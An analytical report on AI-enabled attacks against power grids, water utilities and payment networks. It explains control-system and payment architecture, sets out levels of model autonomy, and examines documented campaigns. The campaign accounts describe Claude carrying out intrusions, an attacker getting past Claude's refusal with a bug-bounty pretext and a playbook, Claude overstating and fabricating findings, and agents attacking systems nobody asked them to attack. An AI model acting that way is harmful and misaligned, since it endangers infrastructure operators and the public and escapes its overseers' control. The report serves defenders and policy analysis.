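# AI-enabled cyberattacks on power grids, industrial systems and payment networks: what has been demonstrated and what remains speculative

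## Control systems, payment networks and the stages of an attack

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in to computer systems in which the attackers use an AI model for some or all of the work. The targets include power grids, water utilities, factories and banks, all of which attackers had reached before they had language models to help them. In December 2015, intruders remotely operated breakers at more than 50 substations in Ukraine and cut power to over 225,000 customers, in what NIST, the US standards institute, calls the first known cyberattack on a power grid. Two months later, thieves broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and sent false payment orders from its own systems. What an AI model adds to such attacks depends on which parts are hard, and that depends on how the targets work.

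### From the sensor to the office network

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Information technology (IT) includes the office machines that handle email and invoices. An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers and operator software that runs one plant, water network or grid.

The lowest level of a control system is a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value and sends a command to a valve, pump or circuit breaker. The level changes, and the sensor measures it again. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer built for this job. The loop can repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, and nobody has to approve each round.

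Operators work one layer up, where they watch the readings on screens and change the target values. If the equipment is spread over a region, as with a grid or a pipeline, they use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers readings at a control centre and sends commands to many distant controllers by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. Above this supervisory layer, a well-designed plant has a buffer network that lets the office get production figures without access to the controls. The top layer is the office network, which has email and web access. Engineers call this stack of layers the Purdue model.

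The layers provide much of the defence, because an intruder who starts from an office email account must cross several boundaries to reach a valve. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that this makes a properly built control network easier to defend than an ordinary office one. Many are not properly built, however, and although OT once ran on isolated, specialised equipment, owners have since moved to ordinary network technology and added remote access. Some controllers are now connected directly to the internet, where an attacker can reach them without crossing the layers.

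### Why old controllers accept commands from anyone

Controllers often have little protection against an attacker who has crossed the last network boundary. Dale Peterson, who runs the industrial security conference S4, estimates that over 90% of protocols (the message formats other machines use to communicate with PLCs) are "insecure by design". This is a practitioner's estimate, not a survey result. Peterson (2025) explains in *OT is the Venice of security infrastructure* that these protocols have no cryptographic means of establishing who sent a command or whether someone altered it on the way. Anyone who can reach the controller over the network can send a correctly formatted command, and the controller will carry it out. NIST gives no percentage but also says that "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level."

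This means an attacker may not need a software flaw for the last step. For example, FrostyGoop, malware aimed at industrial equipment, sent ordinary, well-formed commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Peterson's *And Still Awaiting Calls To Replace Unauthenticated Protocols* pointed out that the equipment receiving them was working exactly as its makers intended.

Age explains part of this. Office computers last three to five years, while OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Many OT components lack the memory and processing power for newer security features. Owners also have good reason to avoid changing a running system. NIST records a case at NASA in which staff applied a security patch to a computer that controlled a large engineering oven. The reboot stopped the oven's control software and kept the alarm from going off. A fire then destroyed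 the spacecraft hardware inside the oven and burned for three and a half hours before anyone found it.

Authenticated versions of the main protocols have existed since the early 2000s. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of interviews with plant owners about why so few use them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, some owners said that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Others worried about delay, because certain protective messages in electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds and checking a signature takes time. They also worried that an expired security certificate might cause a safety message to be dropped. According to WaterISAC's summary, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), CISA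 concluded that the obstacles are cost, complexity and operational risk rather than a lack of technical solutions. None of these obstacles will go away soon, so most controllers will probably go on accepting unsigned commands for years.

### How a payment travels, and where banks check it

A bank payment is a chain of messages that ends in a change to account balances. *How payments work*, published by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes the domestic version. A customer instructs Bank A to pay someone who banks with Bank B. Bank A sends the details to a clearing organisation, which processes payments for many banks and usually bundles them together. The clearing organisation passes instructions to a settlement system, normally at the central bank, where both banks hold accounts. The final transfer from Bank A's account to Bank B's is called settlement. A confirmation comes back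 through the clearing organisation, and Bank B credits its customer, often a day after the payment began. Instant payment systems do the same in seconds. Banks prefer to settle at the central bank because it cannot run short of money or go bankrupt.

Banks in different countries usually have no central bank in common, so a bank keeps an account with a bank abroad and sends it orders to pay out of that account. Many of those orders go over SWIFT, a messaging network owned by its members that connects more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT holds no funds and, as Bits about Money's *Moving money internationally* explains, carries instructions that banks may act on rather than the money itself.

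A payment is checked at several points. The payer's bank confirms that the account has enough money. Only bank staff with the right credentials can create, approve and submit a payment message. *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (Sweet, 2019) lists further controls that central banks encourage. A bank can automatically stop outgoing payments that are too large, go to an unfamiliar payee or leave at an odd hour, and the operator of the payment system can hold a suspicious payment before it settles. Other banks that handle an international payment can also check it. SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) notes that each of the false orders it had studied passed through at least three institutions in three countries, and any of those institutions might have caught it. At the close of each day, the sending bank can compare its own records with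 the statement from the bank that holds its account.

Sweet's slides state that anti-fraud procedures should not undo a payment that has settled, so recovering the money depends on someone freezing it in the account that received it.

Unlike most controllers, payment systems require proof of identity, but attackers can steal it. When SWIFT (2016) warned its customers about a series of frauds, it stressed that nobody had broken into the network itself. The attackers had worked inside the banks, before the messages went out, using real operators' stolen credentials, so the network treated the messages as valid orders from a member.

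Payment networks belong alongside grids because both are shared infrastructure, and failure in either can spread well beyond the first victim. The US government counts financial services, energy and water among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Payment networks are not cyber-physical in the strict sense, though, because a false payment only changes a ledger entry, while a false command to a PLC can open a valve.

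Failures spread differently in power grids and payment networks, though. In a NIST example, a grid's SCADA system loses its microwave links. Without monitoring, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes blackouts that reach refineries and water treatment works. In payment networks, much of the spread comes from the precautions other banks take. According to Sweet, one breach can undermine confidence in the whole system, and banks then protect themselves in ways that can lead to gridlock. A large, sudden buildup of unsettled payments could then trigger wider financial instability. The Bangladesh theft raised that worry among central banks but did not halt a payment system.

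### The two stages of an industrial attack

In 2011 three analysts at Lockheed Martin described computer intrusions as a "kill chain", a series of steps that a defender can interrupt at any point. Assante and Lee adapted the idea to industrial targets, mainly by splitting the chain in two.

Stage 1 is an ordinary intrusion, mostly into IT systems. The attackers research the target, largely from public sources, and gain their first access to the network through a route such as a malicious document or a stolen remote-access password. They set up channels for controlling compromised machines, often more than one in case the defenders find the first. Then they explore the network, collect passwords and copy documents. A data thief could stop there, but an industrial attacker uses the documents to prepare the next stage, because the office network holds a good deal of information about the plant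 and its engineering. Stage 1 ends when the attackers have compromised the control system and can move on to the next stage.

Stage 2 can begin long after Stage 1. The attackers use the stolen data to develop a capability for one particular installation. They usually do this work out of the victim's sight, so defenders have few chances to notice it. The attackers test the capability on identical or similar equipment, which they may have to buy, before delivering it and carrying out the attack. During the attack, they may feed operators false readings so that everything looks normal.

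An attack needs a second stage because access to a controller does not by itself give the attacker control over the physical result. Peterson writes that disabling a PLC is trivial, but an attacker who wants to alter the physical process can do only what the connected equipment allows. Causing predictable damage requires an understanding of the process, the machinery and which changes would do harm. It also requires a way around the safety systems that engineers install to prevent such damage.

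Havex, a spying program described by Assante and Lee, gathered information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but investigators never documented a second stage. Stuxnet, their other case, went through both stages. Its makers collected data for years, until they knew the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz perhaps better than its own engineers did, and then sent in an updated version that forced centrifuges to destroy themselves.

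The model has gaps, some of which Assante and Lee point out. An attacker can skip Stage 1 if the controllers face the internet, or if the plant's files have already leaked from a supplier. Physical effects can also happen without Stage 2. NIST describes a routine scan of a live control network that set a nine-foot robotic arm swinging through half a circle. An intruder, or an AI model exploring an unfamiliar network at speed, could cause a similar accident. Two case studies are also weak support for a general theory, particularly in a field where, as Assante and Lee admit, forensic evidence is sparse. But the model is right that crude disruption is much easier than designed, repeatable damage.

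### The stages of a payment theft

Large thefts from banks follow a comparable path: access, learning the workflow, issuing the instruction, and getting the money out. SWIFT's *The Evolving Cyber Threat to the Banking Community* (2017) describes a case with all four stages. Investigators could not establish how the attackers got into the bank's internal payment systems. For several months, the attackers recorded keystrokes and screens to learn how the staff did their work. Then, over three hours on the night before a public holiday, they bypassed the login checks on the messaging software and sent false payment orders to banks in several countries. Afterward they wiped logs and released ransomware across the network, probably as a distraction. The bank still spotted the false payments quickly, and authorities abroad froze the money.

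The months of watching serve the same purpose as Stage 2 development in an industrial attack, and they give the thieves the banking equivalent of process knowledge. But the thieves gain it on the victim's live systems, where someone may notice them. SWIFT reported in 2019 that in most cases where it and its partners had identified a targeted bank early, the attackers were still watching and had not reached the payment systems.

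Attacks on payment networks require a final stage, getting the money out, that attacks on industrial systems don't. An attacker who sets out to destroy a centrifuge has finished once it is destroyed, but a thief gains nothing from a stolen payment until somebody withdraws it. That requires "mule" accounts that the thief controls at the receiving end, and he would still have to find them even if an AI model wrote a perfect payment order.

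### Field evidence, test evidence and projection

Claims about AI in such attacks rest on three grades of evidence. Field evidence records what attackers did to a real victim and what resulted. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Lee's industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos found that Anthropic's model Claude had identified a server linking the office network to the utility's operational technology (OT), without any prompting about industrial systems, and had run a large batch of password guesses against it. The guesses failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the OT. The case is therefore field evidence of a model finding an industrial target and trying to break in, but not of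 a model operating industrial equipment.

Even when an incident is well documented, it can be unclear whether the AI model only assisted people, carried out the attack alone, or did something in between. It can also be unclear how much uplift the model gave, meaning how much it helped the attacker beyond the tools already available.

Test evidence comes from attacks that people try under controlled conditions. In Project Basecamp, presented at the S4 conference in 2012, researchers showed, without harming any plant, that common controllers were insecure by design, and they released software so that others could confirm it. Tests of AI models mostly take place on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. A good test establishes whether an attack is possible in that set-up. How far the result applies to a working plant depends on how much of the plant's unusual equipment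 and monitoring by operators the testers included.

Projection is reasoning from known facts to an event that nobody has yet seen. It often appears in the same document as field evidence, and sometimes in the same paragraph. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. This is field evidence, although the agencies named no victims, so readers have to take their word for it. They also judged that the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later, which is an inference about motive. Their warning that unauthorised access "could result in" equipment damage and danger to staff is projection. It may well be sound, but the advisory doesn't describe any equipment damage or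 injuries.

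## How much of the attack the model carries out

The phrase "AI-driven attack" can mean anything from a hacker asking a chatbot to tidy up a script to a program working its way through a government network unsupervised. Five questions help to tell such cases apart: who chose the target, who chose each next step, who supplied the expertise, who recovered when something went wrong, and who decided when to stop.

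### Four levels of involvement

In an assisted attack, people carry out the intrusion and use a model for parts of it, such as writing malware or reading stolen documents. The attackers choose the target and the steps. If the model writes a script that doesn't work, they have to notice the problem, then fix the script or ask again.

In a supervised attack, the model carries out most of the steps. It usually runs as an agent, which means that software connects it to tools and returns the result of each action so that it can choose the next one. People still pick the targets and approve the main decisions, and they can stop the operation at any time.

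In an autonomous attack, a person gives a model an objective, and the model plans and carries out every step itself, from gaining access to stealing data or damaging a machine. The person may name a specific victim or only a kind of victim, but nobody reviews the model's choices during the attack.

In an unprompted attack, a model attacks a system that nobody asked it to attack. It may do so by going outside a legitimate task it was given. Even a clumsy or incomplete attack can be unprompted, because this level concerns who chose the target. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 without anyone having asked them to. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by two models it was testing and said it knew of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons'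 *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

| Who does it? | Assisted | Supervised | Autonomous | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target | People | People | People set the objective, and the model may pick victims within it | The model |
| Chooses the next step | People | Mostly the model, with human approval at some points | The model | Mostly the model |
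| Supplies the expertise | Mostly people | Mostly the model | The model | Mostly the model |
| Recovers from errors | People | The model, while people check its results | The model | Mostly the model |
| Decides to stop | People | People | The model | The model, or whoever catches it |

Real cases rarely fit a single column in every row. A criminal may choose the victims and decide when to stop but know almost nothing about the systems the model is breaking into. His approval of the model's actions then means less than it seems to, because he can't judge them.

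### Why "the AI did 90% of the work" settles little

Suppose a model spends 50 hours mapping a bank's network and learning how its staff approve payments. A person then spends five minutes deciding whether to send false payment orders. Measured by time, the model has done more than 99% of the work, but the person decides whether the spying becomes theft. An industrial attack has a similar decision point between learning how to command a controller and sending it a command.

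The model's share of the work can be small and still important. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude recognised the server that led towards the water utility's controls, a step that took up a tiny part of the operation. So the percentage of work done by the model is useful only alongside a list of the decisions that people kept for themselves. Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 show how much that list can vary.

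### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to extort victims in several countries. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal obtained health records and financial information and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though victims may have paid far less.

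Claude wrote code, and according to The Hacker News (2025), the criminal also let it make "tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take from a victim's network. Claude also read the victims' financial records to work out how large a ransom to demand.

By the five questions, this is a supervised attack, though the supervisor had a lot to do. The model supplied much of the expertise and chose many of the steps, but Anthropic wrote three months later that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". It was comparing the case with a campaign it had since found, in which people did less.

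### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic discovered the second campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and mentions technology companies and government agencies among them, but no bank.

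A human operator entered a target. The group's software then split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of the hacking tools were free and widely used, and the group built the software that connected them to the model.

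Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The company bases this estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, which no person typing instructions could match.

Two examples in the report allow a rough check. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing a way to exploit it and gaining a foothold (an attacker's first working access to a network), while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the total time was roughly 1% to 14%.

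The operators used those minutes to approve the move from exploring a system to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and make the final choice of which data to take and keep. They had also picked the victims. The attack was therefore supervised, even though Anthropic calls it the first documented one "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Both descriptions can be true because Anthropic's phrase is about who executed the steps, and people could still refuse them.

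It is unclear whether the operators ever used that power, because the report doesn't include how often they rejected Claude's recommendations. Two minutes is not long to review several hours of work, and they may have approved some of it with almost no review. The rejection rate would be a better measure of the model's independence than the 80% to 90% figure, because if the operators almost never refused, removing them would have changed little.

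The model was weaker at recovering from errors. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. An agent can try another route when a login visibly fails, but is unlikely to do so if it has recorded the login as successful. Anthropic called these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though that judgement applies to the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

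### Doubts about the evidence

Some outside researchers thought the word "autonomous" went too far because the campaign still needed significant human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Anthropic's own account of the approvals supports their objection.

Outsiders can't check the published evidence, which is a more basic weakness. The November report doesn't name the victims or include the traces that security teams usually share after an intrusion, such as the network addresses the attackers used or samples of their tools. Without those traces, another company can't search its own records for the same group and compare what it finds.

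The 80% to 90% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, could see only the use of Claude. If the operators did some of the work by hand or with another company's model, that work would have left little or no trace in Anthropic's logs, and the estimate of Claude's share would be too high. The figure is best read as an informed estimate by the party best placed to make one. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the story came across, but the story could both help and hurt the company, because it showed off the model's abilities and also showed that its safeguards had failed for a time.

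Anthropic's later publications filled in some of the gaps. A June 2026 analysis by three of its staff describes how Claude moved through one victim's cloud systems and confirms that a person directed the final download. It also states that the group compromised "critical infrastructure targets" but does not identify their sector. The company's September 2026 threat report includes technical traces for several other groups. Outsiders still cannot use these publications to recalculate the model's share of the work in the 2025 campaign.

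### What a catalogue of techniques leaves out

The June 2026 analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined whether standard security tools can record what made that campaign unusual. Security analysts commonly describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use, grouped by purpose into 14 tactics. The analysis matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

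Every observation fitted somewhere in the catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for a model that links the stages of an attack by itself, changes course in real time or carries out steps without human intervention. An analyst can record that a password was stolen and used on a second machine, but not whether a person or a model decided to do this.

According to Guru and colleagues, the espionage group stood out because of the software that let the model chain its techniques together. The group used 30 techniques, a count that would have placed it alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts. The median account in the study used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30.

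Guru and colleagues base part of their case on a risk score that Anthropic invented, on which the group received the maximum of 100. The score adds up points for the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the harm. They acknowledge that it measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The 100 is therefore mostly evidence of Anthropic's concern. But the comparison of technique counts doesn't depend on the score and is enough to show the gap in the catalogue.

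The same data suggest that in most cases of misuse, Claude still assisted the attacker rather than carrying out the attack itself. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it for "lateral movement", which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Yet 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which can act as an agent, so most accounts that had used an agent evidently didn't use it to move through a network.

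That may be changing. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that scored medium-risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Requests to build tools became less common, while requests that imply the attacker is already inside a network became more common. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to classify, so it can't show what share of all attackers works this way.

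### How supervised attacks spread in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method behind the espionage campaign had reached "every class of actors we investigated". In most of the operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the model executed the attack or coordinated other agents, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't establish that the model plays the same role in most misuse of Claude. The cases are useful mainly for showing which decisions attackers were willing to hand over.

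A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the one publicly known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to recover from errors. The agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's malware, then rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. People still chose the targets, which included more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine.

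Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, relied least on their own expertise. They often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of victims, and let it work out how each network was built. Anthropic notes that the operator often may not have understood the systems involved. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work during about 34 hours of extracting login data for more than 40 companies. The operators still wanted money from particular victims and decided what to do with what they stole, but it is hard to see how they could have meaningfully supervised the technical steps.

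A Chinese-speaking group, which included two computing students, kept its research into software flaws running while its members were away. They returned mainly to develop the system, read its output and take part in the break-ins. Giving the system more autonomy in research than in break-ins makes sense for an attacker. A failed experiment in the attacker's own laboratory wastes a little computing time, but a mistake inside a victim's network can expose the whole operation.

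Some attackers have let models act on live targets. A Russian-speaking criminal ran agents that looked for flaws in working websites and exploited them without human supervision. The criminal still chose the websites beforehand and used the results afterwards, so only one stage of the attack was autonomous.

### The reports of August 2026

The strongest public claim of a fully autonomous attack concerns an attack on Taiwan. On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had spent four days in July attacking an Asian government it declined to name. Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), gives Dream's figures: the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight agents worked at once.

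Dream's description suggests that the model handled two of the five decisions, choosing the next step and recovering from errors. The system kept ranking the possible ways in as evidence arrived, according to Paganini (2026), *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, which summarises the Financial Times's account. When one route failed, another agent searched the internet for a new approach. On both counts, this attack went further than the 2025 campaign, in which people had to approve each escalation.

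Observers disagree about how much of the hacking campaign against Taiwan was automated. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said the campaign combined manual operations with help from AI agents. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep said "There's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the victim and set the objective.

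Thomas's point is correct, but an attack can still be autonomous in the sense used here if a person sets the objective. The ministry's statement weakens the claim of autonomy more, because if people carried out some of the steps by hand during the four days, the attack was supervised. Dream's own term was "near-autonomous". CyberScoop reports that Dream also said a system like this takes careful adjustment before it works. Much of the human expertise therefore went in before the attack began.

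Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reported that the government had confirmed hackers used AI agents against Taiwanese agencies in July. The evidence for the scale of the attacks and the agents' degree of autonomy is weaker, because it rests on Dream's reading of an archive of nearly 1,400 files that it found online. Dream refused to share the data with Reuters, so nobody outside Dream has been able to repeat the analysis in public.

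The evidence of a link to the Chinese state is even weaker. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. Internal messages in the archive used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. Experts told Liu that this makes a link to China highly probable, but acknowledged that the attacker could be a private actor. Language is also easy to fake, though there is no sign that anyone did so here.

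Dream said the agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. It did not describe the series of break-ins that some headlines suggested. Even access to the safety agency's office network would not by itself give an attacker control of a reactor.

An AI agent was less successful in another case that summer. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks obtained the attacker's session logs, an unusually direct record of who had done what. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, searched for flaws on its own, downloaded published attack code and tried it on targets. These attempts failed at login barriers, while the attacker's manual attacks succeeded and yielded data, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details deserve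 some caution. If it is right, the agent chose its own steps but could not recover when they failed.

Other August reports describe Chinese groups whose attacks were run by people with help from AI. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and malware development, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes an espionage group that used AI to expand its stock of remote-access malware.

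Another report suggests more delegation. *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) says that researchers at the security company Hunt found the two models built into the main workings of a China-linked spying campaign. The researchers had found an open directory containing the operators' logs, their attack scripts and source code taken from victims. A person could still have approved every important step, so the campaign could have been either supervised or autonomous.

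## From the office network to the control system

An intruder in a utility's office network usually finds a long list of machines, such as mail servers, databases and printers. One of them may exchange data with the equipment that runs the pumps or breakers. An attacker who knows industrial software would recognise it. Someone who came for personal data or a ransom may pass over it because he doesn't know the product's name or can't tell what access to it would be worth.

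This ignorance has probably protected many plants. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers work on IT than on OT. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that hackers have often avoided OT because of the expertise and effort it demands. The protection was never complete, and it was weakening anyway. In its annual review, Dragos (2026) reported a 49% rise in ransomware groups able to reach OT.

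An attacker does not need to know what each machine on the list does if a model can explain it. The best-documented case is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, which was a small part of a much larger campaign.

### The campaign against Mexican government bodies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the campaign while looking for traces hackers had left in public view. It found long conversations between an unknown attacker and Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes that Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so the company had a reason to want attention. But the findings rest largely on the attacker's own records, which are better evidence of how much of an attack a model carried out than an outsider's guess.

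SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report, dates the preparations to November 2025. The attacks ran from late December to mid-February. An early target was the federal tax authority, where Claude resisted at first. The attacker had said the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, but then told Claude to delete logs. Claude replied, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running commands on a live government server. Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign, according to Anthropic.

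The attacker took 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil registry records. Both figures exceed Mexico's population, so neither is a count of people. The attacker also took records from the state of Jalisco about 17,000 victims of domestic violence, and connected a program to the tax authority's live data and used it to build a system for forging tax certificates.

Some of this is disputed. Jalisco's government denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Gambit and Dragos also differ on the number of victims. Gambit counts nine organisations, including the water utility, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the utility.

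### How the attacker divided the work between two models

The attacker used Claude for most of the hands-on work of planning the intrusions, writing tools and running them. Gambit attributed about 75% of the commands executed on victims' machines to Claude. Over 34 sessions, the attacker typed 1,088 prompts and Claude executed 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. The attacker therefore delegated a lot but also kept giving new instructions. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the attacker broke into several of the victims manually.

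A script collected technical data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports. Sorting through stolen material often slows intruders down, and automating it removed much of the delay. Gambit also found that the attacker consulted ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, asking, for example, how to move through a network and how likely the defenders were to notice.

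Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It told reporters that it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but its description of the incident changed. In February it said that it had identified attempts to misuse its models and that its tools had refused to comply, which suggested that they had contributed nothing. In May, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reported a spokesperson as saying that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models, but had used GPT-4.1 "in parallel" to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. Both statements can be true if the models refused requests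 to help with break-ins but accepted requests to summarise files.

OpenAI explained that defenders need the same kind of analysis when they respond to an attack. This is a problem for any safeguard, because a model given only a list of a server's settings has little basis for telling whether a thief or an investigator submitted it.

### The intrusion at the water utility

According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems*, the attacker entered the office network of the utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, in January 2026, probably through a vulnerable web server or with stolen credentials. Gambit later asked Dragos to examine this part of the campaign because of the possible threat to the utility's control systems.

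Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude mapped the machines and found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway. Such gateways pass data between OT and office systems, and staff can use their web pages to monitor and control equipment. Claude identified the product's purpose and rated it a high-value target because of its connection to critical infrastructure. This happened within hours of the attacker gaining access.

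Claude then examined the login page and found that a single password protected it. It read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, including factory defaults, combinations based on the utility's name and passwords stolen earlier from other government systems. Two rounds of automated guessing failed. The attacker gave up on the gateway and looked for data to steal elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or gained a view of the utility's operations.

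The more than 350 files that Dragos examined included the main tool for working inside compromised networks, a 17,000-line program called "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Claude wrote the entire program and named it. The program's 49 modules mapped networks, collected passwords, opened databases and moved from machine to machine, using techniques that were already public. None of the functions that Dragos lists is specific to industrial equipment.

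The program's length is weak evidence of its quality, since a model can easily produce thousands of lines. Dragos was more impressed by how fast Claude repaired and extended its tools when something failed in the victim's network. A separate system for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that such development would ordinarily take days or weeks and that Claude cut it to hours. The estimate rests on the judgement of experienced investigators, not a measured comparison, but it fits other parts of the campaign. At the tax authority, for instance, Claude revised one attack script eight times in seven minutes.

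### The defences that held

The only known attempt on the OT failed because the gateway's password was evidently not a factory default, an obvious variation on the utility's name or one the attacker had already stolen from another agency. This was a weak defence, because one careless choice of password could have let the attacker in.

The attacker tried several ways of spreading elsewhere in the utility's network but had more difficulty than at other victims. SOCRadar credits prompt patching, good maintenance, careful handling of passwords and SMB signing, a setting that lets Windows machines detect forged or altered messages between them. At the state government of Michoacán, by contrast, the attacker collected 2,000 user accounts with passwords stored as plain text.

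These measures limited the damage but did not keep the attacker out. The attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, and Dragos describes the compromise of the office network as significant. Procurement records can reveal which pumps and controllers a utility has bought, the sort of information an industrial attacker collects before preparing a second stage. Nothing indicates that this attacker wanted the records for that purpose. Gambit believes the attacker mainly wanted government employees' identities.

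### What Claude did "independently"

Dragos writes that Claude "independently" identified the importance of the OT environment, assessed its value and investigated ways into it. "Independently" is accurate for the first two. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) likewise notes that nobody had explicitly told Claude to find OT. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and, as far as Dragos could tell, had no plan to attack any.

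Claude's independence was limited, though. It was already surveying a water utility's network on the attacker's orders, and such a survey includes picking out the valuable machines. The attacker also regularly asked for suggestions in conversations about other agencies, such as where else he could find the identities he wanted and which systems to look at next. What Claude did on its own was suggest an industrial gateway to someone who had been collecting personal records.

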